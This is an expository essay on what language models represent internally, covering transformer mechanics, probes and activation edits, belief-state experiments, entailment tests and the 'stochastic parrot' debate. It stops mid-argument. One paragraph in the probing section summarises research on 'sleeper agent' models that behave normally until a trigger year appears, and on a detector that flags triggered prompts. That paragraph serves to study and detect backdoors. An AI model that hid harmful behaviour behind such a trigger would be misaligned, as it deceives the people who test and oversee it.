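# Truth, causation and the structure of reasoning inside language models

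## How language models compute, and what counts as an internal state

A language model is a computer program that calculates, from the words so far, how likely each possible continuation is. The models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large neural networks. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure has adjusted little by little using a vast body of writing. The trained models answer factual questions and solve hard problems in mathematics, although no programmer enters the fact that New Orleans is in Louisiana or a rule for drawing a conclusion from two premises.

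Researchers and philosophers have long disagreed about what goes on inside the network when it predicts text. Some hold that a system cannot predict text well without learning how one statement follows from another. Others hold that training produces only a very large stock of patterns in wording, with no lasting record of what is true or of what causes what. Knowing the training task does not settle the disagreement. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against a "redescription fallacy", which is to infer from the fact that developers trained a system to predict tokens that this is all it does. A training objective shapes a system but does not fully describe what the system ends up doing. A good prediction score does not show how the network achieves it either, so researchers have to look at the network's internal states.

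### From a line of text to a prediction

Before a model can process text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The vocabulary of possible tokens is fixed and usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Next-token prediction is the task of giving each entry a probability, in light of the tokens so far. Training scores every prediction by its loss:

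loss = −log p(the token that actually comes next)

The loss is zero when the model gives the actual token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model starts from "I" and gives the next three tokens probabilities of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.02. The negative natural logarithms are about 3.00, 0.69 and 3.91, and their average, 2.53, is the model's loss on the sentence. Training then adjusts the weights slightly so that the model would give the actual tokens higher probabilities.

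With logarithms to base 2, the loss is the length in bits of the shortest code for the text that someone with the same model could decode. Prediction and compression are in this sense the same task, and Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes the loss as a common yardstick for AI developers. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, tested the idea on English news articles published about a year after the release of the models he used, the open-weight Qwen3 series. The standard compression program gzip needed 3.03 bits per byte of text. The smallest Qwen3 model needed 0.80 and one with 14 billion weights needed 0.60, not counting the models themselves, which are large. So the weights hold regularities that carry over to new text. Both sides of the dispute can accept this, because one cannot tell from the figures whether those regularities concern wording or the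 things the articles describe.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in" to illustrate how they work. For simplicity, we can treat each word as one token. The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. At this stage the vector encodes little more than which token it is, so "Orleans" gets the same vector here as it would in "the Duke of Orleans".

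The four vectors then pass through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. Each layer makes two additions to each vector. If h is the vector at one position on entering a layer, then:

h′ = h + attention(h and the vectors at earlier positions)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The result, h″, enters the next layer. These vectors are the model's activations, one for each token position and layer. Each step adds to the existing vector, so the activation at any layer is the starting vector plus everything the layers below have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI developer Anthropic, describes it as a shared memory at each position that every layer reads from and writes to.

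Attention moves information between positions. The model multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The better the query at "in" matches the key at "Orleans", the more of the value at "Orleans" the model adds to the vector at "in". The model computes each match as a dot product, then scales and normalises the results so that the weights over all positions sum to 1. Each layer has many attention heads, which carry out this process in parallel. A position can receive information from earlier positions but not later ones, so "Orleans" can receive information from "New" but not from "is". The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is a small conventional network that transforms the vector at each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks,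 associates the MLP with transforming features and retrieving facts.

A model could therefore plausibly process the prompt in three steps. Attention brings "New" into the vector at "Orleans", which then represents the city. MLPs add facts about the city, including its state. Attention in later layers then carries the state to the vector at "in". The architecture allows this process but doesn't guarantee it, so experiments are needed to find out whether a particular model works this way.

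After the final layer, the model uses only the vector at the last position to predict the next token. It multiplies this vector by an output matrix with one row per vocabulary entry, which gives each entry a score, and converts the scores into probabilities. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. That completes one forward pass. To produce longer text, the software picks a token, often by a weighted random draw, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again.

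*Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) pictures the whole computation as a grid, with token positions along the bottom and layers going up, in which information flows only upward and to the right. This has a consequence for reasoning. Something that the model works out in layer 40 at one position can reach later positions only from layer 41 on. To send it through the lower layers again, the model has to write it out as a token. (Some experimental designs add loops that relax this limit; *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) classifies them.)

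Pretraining on raw text produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then adjusts the weights using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer or that a program verifies as correct. Raschka summarizes post-training as giving the model access to knowledge it gained in pretraining. Evidence from a base model may not apply to the assistant that developers build from it, because an activation pattern may change or acquire a different role during post-training.

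### What persists, and what a conversation leaves behind

Information can persist in three places: the weights, the stored activations of the current context, and the text already written.

The weights change during training but not during ordinary use, so answering a question does not alter them. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain this in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on text generation.

The stored activations are the keys and values that each layer has computed for earlier tokens. The software caches them to avoid recomputing them. In the usual procedure, which *InfoFlow KV* (2026) describes, one forward pass fills the cache for the whole prompt, and each generated token then adds a new entry. The cache therefore grows with the text, and *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (2026) contrasts this with a memory of fixed size. Later tokens never alter earlier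 entries. If a story places a key in a drawer and then moves it to a pocket, the model cannot overwrite what it computed at "drawer", so the correction has to come from activations at later positions.

*On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) treats this cache as an exact internal state of the system because the cache and the next token together determine everything that follows in the computation. The cache is therefore a real memory, but its contents are determined by the weights and the text.

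The text includes the user's messages, the model's output, any documents the software has inserted, and any reasoning the model has written before its answer.

After a conversation ends, the software eventually discards the cache. The conversation does not change the weights. Herrmann and Levinstein note that the model begins each new conversation in the same state, with no memory of previous prompts. Products that appear to remember a user do so by saving text and inserting it into later prompts. If the software saves a full transcript and feeds it back to the same model, the model recomputes the same activations, apart from small numerical differences. If it saves only a summary, any other information in the earlier activations is lost.

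The charge that models have "no lasting internal record" of truth can therefore mean two different things. It can mean that no activation outlives its context. This is correct for standard transformers but settles very little, because a person's thought about New Orleans also ends, and only the capacity to have it again lasts. The more serious version, which experiments have to test, is that the weights fail to produce the same internal marking of a statement as true when the surrounding text changes.

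### Two meanings of "causal chain"

"Causal chain" can refer to a series of steps inside the network, each causing the next. Every forward pass is trivially such a chain, since the activations in each layer produce those in the next. Calling it a causal chain is more interesting when the steps match those of an inference. Suppose a prompt asks how many legs the animal that spins webs has. If middle layers produce an activation that stands for "spider", and later layers turn it into "eight", the network has gone through the inference in order. Researchers describe such sequences as circuits. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a part of the model's computational graph whose nodes are components or representations and whose edges are flows of information between them.

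The same phrase can also refer to what a model represents about the world, such as that rain makes a road wet but hosing down the road does not bring rain. A model with this knowledge could work out what would happen if someone intervened. Millière and Buckner write that some researchers set stricter requirements for a "world model", including the ability to infer unobserved causes and evaluate counterfactuals.

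Evidence that a model works through inner steps does not show that it has causal knowledge. The question about the spider calls for two steps, but spinning webs does not cause a spider to have eight legs. A correct causal sentence also does not show that the network went through any steps, since a model could complete "the road is wet because it" with "rained" just because those words often occur together.

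### Reading activations and changing them

The most common tool for finding information in a network is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on activations. To look for truth, they run a set of true and false statements through a model and save an activation h for each one, such as the activation at the last token in a middle layer. They then fit a direction w and a constant b so that w·h + b is high for true statements and low for false ones. Training the probe does not change the language model. Researchers then test the probe on new statements, often using a score called AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement receives a higher value than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

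A high score shows that the activations contain information about the label. Later layers may ignore that information, so the score does not show that the model uses it. The probe may also have found something other than truth. If the true statements in the set are also the more familiar ones, a probe for familiarity would score just as well. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that the activations still carry correlational information about truth in such a case. This is correct, but most readers would take the result to show much more.

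A probe's high accuracy may also reflect its own flexibility, because a flexible enough classifier can find a pattern in almost anything. To check for this, Barez and colleagues recommend training the same kind of probe on the same inputs with random labels, called a control task, and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. If a probe reaches 95 percent on the real labels and 90 percent on random ones, the 95 percent means little. Simple linear probes reduce this problem, but they miss information that the network encodes in a more complicated form, so a failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is absent.

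A detector can be accurate without explaining how a model produces the behaviour it detects, as one example from the survey shows. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) studied "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a trigger, such as a particular year, appears in the prompt. They built a detector from the average difference between activations on contrasting answers, such as "yes" and "no" to the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous. The detector separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 0.99, although the examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The researchers argued that the two kinds of prompt produced such different activations that many directions would have separated them, which makes triggered prompts easy to detect.

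To find out what a model uses, researchers change an activation during a forward pass and observe the output. One method erases information by removing the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If erasing information from a model makes it worse at a related task, the model probably relied on that information. Millière and Buckner cite a study in which erasing information about whether a subject is singular or plural made a model worse at choosing a matching verb.

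Another method, activation patching, copies the relevant part of an activation from the run on one input into the run on a different input. If the output moves towards what the first input would have produced, the copied part carries information that the model uses. The Anthropic paper describes a narrower edit, in which researchers measure how strongly an activation points along the directions for two concepts, then swap the two values and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Such a change can affect the prediction at that position and at every later one.

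These experiments give stronger evidence than probes, but they can also mislead. An erasure may leave some of the information in place, or it may lower performance by damaging neighbouring information. If nothing changes, the model may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same answer by another route. The results of patching depend on which layer and position the researcher chooses.

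### Four claims of rising strength

Many disagreements about "what models know" come from confusing claims that need different evidence. Suppose a probe separates true from false statements about where cities are.

The weakest claim is that the information can be read out. Good results on new city statements are enough to support it, provided they are well above the results on a control task.

A stronger claim is that the model uses the information. If it does, editing the activation along the probe's direction should change the output in the predicted way, for instance by making the model treat "New Orleans is in Louisiana" as false when it answers a question about the city. Philosophers who write about representation usually require both information and use, and Millière and Buckner add that a representation must be capable of being wrong. They suggest testing this when a model wrongly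 produces a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers would check whether the probe detects "plural" in the activation, then shift the activation to "singular". If the model then produces a singular verb, the mistake probably came from a false internal state.

A further claim is that the signal holds across contexts. If it does, the same probe should work without retraining on other subjects, on negated sentences and in the middle of a long conversation, and the same edit should still have its effect. If these tests fail, the model may have no general marking of truth, or it may have one that the probe missed because a narrow set of training examples led it to detect something similar instead.

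The strongest claim is that the state amounts to a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein require the state to be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used by the model. They treat each requirement as a matter of degree, so a state can be more or less belief-like. A sceptic may accept that truth can be read from a model's activations, and even that the model uses this information, while denying that the model believes anything.

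## The case that predicting text teaches inference

Most text has causes outside itself. The weather affects what a forecaster writes, and the facts of a fictional murder affect what the detective announces. A language model never receives these causes as data, only the words they help to produce. Those who think that prediction teaches inference argue that training favours models that work out the causes. If a hidden cause affects the next word, a model that works it out from the words so far will predict better than one that does not.

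Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and at the time its chief scientist, gave a well-known version of the argument in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022). Suppose a model has processed a mystery novel up to the last page, where the detective is about to name the culprit. The next word is a name. If the model guesses it well, or at least narrows the choice to two or three suspects, then in Sutskever's view it must have understood something significant about the novel. He called the argument intuitive and added a caveat: "understanding" is a nebulous concept, while anyone can measure how well a network predicts. In March 2023 he made a stronger claim to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. To predict the next token well, he said, is to understand "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". That reality includes the thoughts,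 feelings and ideas of the people who write, and he held that a model could deduce all of these from text. (Whether a writer is telling the truth would be another such cause, which is one reason to expect models to track truth.)

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the same case in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), saying that "to predict the next word you have to understand the sentences." His evidence was a riddle he had devised for GPT-4. The rooms of a house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room white in two years. GPT-4's answer was to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones to fade. That is correct, but one riddle is not enough to show how the network reached its answer.

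An older example of Hinton's is more informative, because the network was small enough to inspect. *Learning to predict the next word*, a set of lecture slides by Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky, describes a network that learned facts about two family trees, one English and one Italian, each with 12 people. Every fact has three terms, such as "Colin has-father James", and the network had to predict the third from the first two. Six units near the input came to represent nationality, generation and branch of the family, although no one had entered these categories. The network could then combine them. For example, if the person belongs to the third generation and the relationship is one generation up, the answer belongs to the second. When Hinton held back four facts from training, the network chose the right person out of 24 for about three of them. Four test cases are very few, but the mechanism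 is clear. Hinton later used a tiny language model from 1985 to explain word meaning in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*.

In a passage on speech recognition, the slides by Hinton and colleagues also note that words can be "predicted quite well without full understanding", which counts against the argument. For years the standard method just counted how often each sequence of three words occurred. The argument therefore depends on how much better than "quite well" a model must predict before it has to infer the hidden causes.

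### Belief states

The argument becomes exact if the hidden cause is a simple random process. Suppose two sources, A and B, produce a stream of 0s and 1s, with only one source active at a time. Source A emits a 1 with probability 0.9, and source B with probability 0.2. After each digit, the active source switches with probability 0.1. An observer knows these rules but sees only the digits, and initially considers A and B equally likely to be active.

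Suppose the first digit is a 1. The probability that source A was active and produced it is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the same probability for source B is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so the probability that A was active is 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.818. The source may switch before the next digit, which lowers the probability of A to 0.818 × 0.9 + 0.182 × 0.1 = 0.754. The probability that the next digit is a 1 is then 0.754 × 0.9 + 0.246 × 0.2 = 0.728.

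This pair of probabilities, 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, is the observer's belief state. ("Belief" here means only a probability distribution over hidden states, so a system can have one without meeting the stricter requirements for belief that philosophers discuss.) Longer sequences work the same way:

| Digits so far | Probability that A is now active | Probability that the next digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
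| none | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 1, 1 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 1, 0 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| 0, 1 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The last two rows contain the same digits in a different order, so a predictor that only counted 1s would get at least one of them wrong. Tracking the source also lowers the expected loss on the second digit, from 0.69 for an observer who ignores the first digit to 0.61 for one who updates on it.

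For any number of hidden states, one formula covers the whole update:

η′ = η T(x) / (sum of the entries of η T(x))

Here η is the row of current probabilities and x is the token that has just appeared. T(x) is a table whose entry in row i and column j gives the probability that state i emits x and state j comes next. In the example, the rows of T(1) are (0.81, 0.09) and (0.02, 0.18). Multiplying (0.5, 0.5) by this table gives (0.415, 0.135), and dividing by the sum, 0.55, gives (0.75, 0.25) as before. Given these probabilities, no other information about the past would improve the observer's predictions.

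A language model has to learn the rules during training, then infer from the evidence in each new text which state the process is in. The formula gives the right answer at every step, so researchers can check whether a trained network computes that answer.

### Belief states inside trained transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) carried out this check in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained small transformers on sequences from processes they had designed. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief over three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners, and the ideal beliefs for Mess3 sequences form a fractal inside it. When the researchers fitted a linear map from the final-layer activations, each a list of 64 numbers, to the ideal beliefs, the mapped activations reproduced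 the fractal.

A flexible enough map might produce the shape by itself, so the team ran several controls. When they fitted the map on 20 percent of the data, it still worked on the other 80 percent. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training and became more accurate as the loss fell.

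The Mess3 result could reflect next-token probabilities alone, because Mess3's belief states differ in much the same way as those probabilities, which any good predictor must compute. A second process, Random-Random-XOR, separates the two. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ, so the first bit doesn't help predict the second but is needed to predict the third. Shai and colleagues found that distances between belief states accounted very well for distances between the corresponding points in the network (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), while differences in next-token probabilities accounted for them poorly (R² = 0.31). The network had kept information that was useful only for predicting later tokens. No single layer held all of this information, and the fit succeeded only when the researchers combined the activations from every layer.

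For a recurrent network, which carries a single state forward, this result follows from a theorem. If the state drops a distinction that matters later, the network cannot recover it. The theorem does not carry over directly to transformers, because they can use attention to retrieve information from earlier tokens when it becomes relevant. The evidence that trained transformers keep the distinction anyway is therefore experimental.

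The 2024 experiments did not test how the network performs the update. The formula works through a text one token at a time, while attention handles all earlier positions in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) reports that attention in networks trained on Mess3 starts from the probabilities before any evidence and adds a separate correction for each earlier token, with smaller corrections for more distant ones. If we apply this rule to the two sources above, the probability of A after two 1s in a row comes to 0.50 + 0.255 + 0.204 = 0.96, where the exact answer is 0.85. After three it comes to 1.12, which is too large to be a probability. Attention alone therefore cannot produce the exact probabilities. In the trained networks, the activations just after attention formed a different fractal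 from the correct one. The researchers could predict this fractal from the additive rule, and the MLP that followed turned it into something close to the correct one. So the network does compute the inference, but by a different method from the textbook formula.

Real text has many hidden causes at once, and the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five hidden processes running together. At each step the input was a single token from a vocabulary of 433, with nothing to indicate that five processes lay behind it. A joint belief over all combinations of states would vary in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 10. The trained networks used about 10, with each process in its own set of directions at right angles to the others, even when the network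 was large enough to represent the full joint belief. If something similar happens in language models, a network of ordinary size could track many hidden causes. Separate beliefs lose information when the causes are linked, but even then the networks represented the processes separately early in training and only later added dimensions to recover the lost accuracy.

All of these experiments used artificial sequences. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) came closer to real language. An existing model, Gemma-2-2B, wrote 400,000 short documents while software added one of eight unrelated directions to its activations at each token. The choice of direction was the hidden variable, which stayed the same for about 20 tokens on average and then moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea trained a new model with 110 million weights only on the resulting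 text. A linear probe on this model identified the active direction 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing and 76.2 percent for an ideal observer with full access to the writing model. The probe matched the ideal observer's full belief state only moderately, with an R² of 0.49.

A control model trained on text in which the variable jumped to any of the other seven directions still reached an R² of 0.41 on the ring documents. Most of the original model's score therefore reflects the ability to recognise each direction's effect on the wording and to add up that evidence. Knowing how the variable moves contributed only about 0.08. But the original model did learn the ring. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight items in a circle, the true order fitted its activations best, while that order did not stand out for the control model.

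The evidence from a model trained on ordinary text is much weaker. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that behave like a belief over three or more hidden states, and found 13 candidates. In five, the position between the extremes predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than any single feature did, on at least one of two sets of samples. None of three randomly assembled groups passed this test. Activation edits supported only one of the five, which scored 0.42 against a best of 0.36 for the random groups. Its extremes seem to correspond to third-, first- and second-person text, though an automatic classifier could hardly recognise the second-person text. Levinson calls the findings preliminary. Even if they hold up, grammatical person is much more directly visible in a text than the identity of a murderer.

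### Entailment in sentence probabilities

Inference can mean working out a hidden state, but it can also mean recognising that one sentence follows from another, as "John has a cat" follows from "John has at least two cats". Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, set out to prove that this relation can also be extracted from a perfect predictor's probabilities. They were arguing against a claim by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller that training on the form of language alone cannot, even in principle, teach meaning.

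The proof treats a sentence as true in some possible worlds and false in others. Sentence x entails sentence y if y is true in every world where x is true. The simplest version assumes that speakers choose at random among all the sentences they believe. If n sentences are true in a speaker's world, each has a probability of 1/n. Now compare two short texts, "x, then y" and "x, then x again". In a world where both sentences are true, each text has a probability of 1/n². In a world where x is true and y is false, the repetition still has a probability of 1/n², but "x, then y" has a probability of zero. Averaged over all worlds, the two texts are therefore equally likely only if no world of the second kind exists, which is the definition of entailment:

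x entails y if and only if p(x, y) = p(x, x)

Speakers need not be right for this to work, since they only have to say what they believe. But real people do not choose among true sentences at random. The second version therefore uses a model of speakers inspired by the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people try to be informative without saying more than they need to. The probability of a text in a given world rises with the information it gives a listener and falls with its cost, such as its length:

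p(text | world) ∝ exp(α × information − cost)

The number α sets how much the speaker cares about being informative. A speaker of this kind would rarely say "I have two cats. I have a cat", because the second sentence tells the listener nothing new. To find out how rare a completely redundant y should be, one can look at how often y follows itself. Merrill and colleagues derived this test:

x entails y if and only if p(x, y) / p(x, end) = p(y, y) / p(y, end)

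where "end" means that the text stops there. If y adds no information after x, only the cost of saying y and the cost of stopping determine the left side. The same two costs determine the right side, so the ratios are equal. If y does add information, the left side should be larger. An erratum later weakened the "if" half of the test: equal ratios do not guarantee entailment, because the ratios can also come out nearly equal when y almost contradicts x.

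The result gives a precise reason why text alone can carry information about meaning, but it rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that listeners absorb every sentence completely, so speakers never repeat themselves for emphasis or in case someone missed a point. The theorem also concerns the true probabilities of texts, which no one has. Merrill and colleagues estimated how many sentences one would need to approximate those probabilities by counting and then apply the test. Four-word sentences would require about 10¹⁰, roughly the size of GPT-3's training set. Ten-word sentences would require about 10¹⁷, or ten million such training sets.

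A language model can assign probabilities to sentences it has never seen, which might avoid the problem. In a toy language with three possible worlds and seven utterances, simple models trained on simulated Gricean speakers separated entailed pairs from other pairs better than chance. Merrill and colleagues doubted that this would work for natural language. The test needs an accurate value for p(y, y), the probability that someone says the same sentence twice in a row. Such repetition is so rare that a model could get this probability badly wrong with almost no effect on its loss.

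### The test on real models

Two years later, a partly overlapping team, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), tried the test in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* They computed the score from the probabilities of models from GPT-2 to Llama-2, using standard collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. The score distinguished entailed pairs from the rest imperfectly but well above chance, though in the wrong direction. Under the theory, an entailed sentence should be an unlikely continuation because it is redundant, but the models gave entailed sentences higher probabilities than others. The reversed test worked better for models that predicted text better, and its accuracy rose during the training of one model, Pythia-12b.

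The reversal might occur because the theory of speakers is wrong. To check, Merrill and colleagues searched books, news, reviews and Wikipedia for sentences already entailed by the five before them. They found such sentences at rates between 0.24 and 1.88 percent, whereas they had expected at most about 0.005 percent from speakers who avoid redundancy. About 44 percent of the cases were repetitions, as when a reviewer complains about a lemon in a beer and then insists that it was not an orange. Another 36 percent were summaries or conclusions. In one Wikipedia passage, for example, the writer rules out the alternatives for a fossil species and then states which group it must belong to.

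People, in other words, often write down what follows from what they have just written. Merrill and colleagues suggest that an explanation makes its conclusion easier to take in, and that this lowers the cost of stating it. If the effect is large enough, it would outweigh the penalty for redundancy and reverse the test. For the hidden-cause argument this is, if anything, good news. Where a text states premises and then a conclusion, a model that can draw the conclusion has an advantage on the very next sentence. (How far models benefit from text that keeps related facts close together is a separate matter, which belongs with written reasoning.)

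Another possible explanation is that an entailed sentence usually shares its topic and many of its words with the sentence before it, and a model would assign it a high probability for that reason alone. A model that responds to such overlap would be expected to show the reversed pattern, and a comparison with a baseline built on sentence length does not rule this out. Overlap does not explain some of the narrower tests as easily. Pairs built around "all" and "some" followed the reversed pattern, while pairs built around "and" and "or" followed the original theory. No one has yet explained why the direction depends on the construction. The results support the claim that next-word probabilities carry some information about entailment, but they are weak evidence that the models work out whether one sentence follows from another.

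### From ideal prediction to actual training

Sutskever's argument concerns a model that predicts extremely well, and the entailment proof concerns one that predicts perfectly. Actual training lowers an average loss over a finite amount of text, and some inferences barely affect that average. In the detective novel example, suppose the book has 100,000 tokens and five equally likely suspects. Compared with guessing evenly among them, solving the crime lowers the loss by log 5, or about 1.6, on the one token that names the culprit, which averages to 0.000016 per token over the book. Other tokens near the end may also depend on the solution, and a skill that helps with one novel may help with many other texts. Still, solving the mystery lowers the loss far less than getting grammar and style right, so training only weakly favors real deduction over a rough guess based on the habits of crime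 writers.

*Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) analyses an idealised kind of text in which each document has its own hidden context. After a story about friends in a bar, for example, "ordered a" should lead to "beer" more often than to "three course menu". Learning this by counting word sequences is impractical, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 900 million different pairs. The paper instead assumes that similar tokens behave similarly and that all documents share the same basic linguistic rules. It then proves limits on a transformer's prediction error that depend on the number of documents, their length and the size of the vocabulary. This result supports the view that a transformer can pick up a hidden context from a limited amount of text, but it applies to a network that has minimised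 its training loss, and only to text that fits these assumptions.

Perfect prediction does not determine how a network represents information internally. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, proves two results. First, multiplying every final activation by an invertible matrix and adjusting the output matrix to compensate leaves the predictions unchanged. This is fairly harmless, since a linear probe can be adjusted in the same way. Second, a network can predict the next token perfectly while part of its activation varies at random, because the output matrix ignores that part. Hong also points out that having enough information to predict the next token is a weaker condition than having enough to predict the whole future. Shai and colleagues report that a researcher set a transformer's weights by hand so that it predicted the Random-Random-XOR process perfectly,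 but its activations did not represent the belief states linearly. Networks trained by gradient descent do represent them linearly, so the representations found in the experiments depend on the training method as well as the task.

Infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same stream of tokens. Shai and colleagues expect a network to represent beliefs over the states of the smallest such process, but those states may not be the real causes. In the detective novel, distinguishing "the butler did it" from "the author wants readers to suspect the butler" improves a model's predictions only where the two lead to different words.

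## The case that models learn only the patterns of text

Everything a language model learns about the world in pretraining comes from text. Critics draw several conclusions from this: models cannot learn what words mean, they have no concern for truth, they keep no lasting state, and their good answers do not come from reasoning. People often use the phrase "stochastic parrot" for all of these, which makes the dispute hard to settle because each conclusion needs different evidence. For example, a model could reason well about coconuts without being able to recognise one.

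### Form without meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a relation between the expressions of a language and the purposes for which people use them:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E contains expressions and I contains communicative intents, such as getting someone to open a window. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. Bender and Koller also define an expression's conventional meaning as what stays the same across all its uses, and they require that one can test it for truth against a model of the world. Both definitions relate language to something outside language. They use "language model" to mean any system trained only to predict strings. Such a system receives only expressions, so they conclude that no amount of text can teach it either relation.

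In Bender and Koller's best-known illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that knows no English but is very good at statistics taps the cable, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that about similarly worded messages. A may accept this reply, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A. She asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, and the octopus cannot help.

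Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 a version of the bear question. One of its five answers was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also gave it "Three plus five equals", got seven, six, ten and five among the replies, and concluded that no pure language model could solve the problem. Later base models complete such sums easily, so that forecast was wrong, but this doesn't answer their argument that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning even in principle.

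The best reply is the hidden-cause argument. What A and B write depends on how ropes stretch and how far coconuts fly, so an octopus that worked these things out would predict their messages better. Bender and Koller object that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and responses. But this is a problem only if memorising pairs is all the octopus can do. If it had learned how ropes and weights behave, it could work out a response to a message about a catapult even if it had never come across one.

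A second thought experiment exposes a weak point in the argument. A model trains on all the Java code that programmers have shared on GitHub and then has to execute a program. Bender and Koller hold that the code alone contains no information about how to do this. Colleagues pointed out that the code includes unit tests, which specify the output a function should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to identify and interpret them. It is not clear why the developer would need to do this, since the tests are also text and a model that works out the right output will predict the next token better. English has similar passages, such as sums with their answers and experiments with their results.

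The point about reference still holds. The octopus could know everything that the messages imply about coconuts and still fail to pick one out from a row of objects. It also has no thought of its own to share with A. But neither limitation has to prevent inference, as an example from Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) shows. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, and we can know this without having seen a squirgle. Bender and Koller also exempt systems that learn from more than text, for instance from text paired with photographs, so their argument does not directly cover the many current models that train on images.

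The slogan came a year later. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how probably they combine, "without any reference to meaning". They deny that its text has behind it any communicative intent, any model of the world or any model of the reader's mind. Their reason is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That is a fair reason to deny intent. It is a poor reason to deny a world model, because a network might form one simply to predict better. (Other critics speak of "causal parrots", which repeat causal facts without causal knowledge.)

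"Stitching together" is also a misleading description of the mechanism. Shanahan, who shares many of these doubts, writes that a model could not solve unfamiliar reasoning problems if it only cut and pasted fragments of its training text. The parrot paper has a better case on accountability. It suggests that one test of whether a system has communicative intent is whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of its output, which no experiment on activations could establish.

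### No commitment to truth

Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, bases his own argument on how models complete prompts. Given "The first person to walk on the Moon was", a model may answer "Neil Armstrong". This looks like a statement about history, but Shanahan says the user has really asked which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human writing. A model likewise completes "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", and a prompt about where Frodo Baggins returned after the destruction of the ring with "the Shire". Armstrong's walk is a fact about the real world, Frodo's return is a fact about an invented one, and the star is little more than part of a familiar string of words, yet the model produces all three answers in the same way. Shanahan concludes that knowing "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is not the same as knowing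 where Burundi is. In support, he notes that a model can predict that "little" follows "Twinkle twinkle" even though those words state no fact that it could know.

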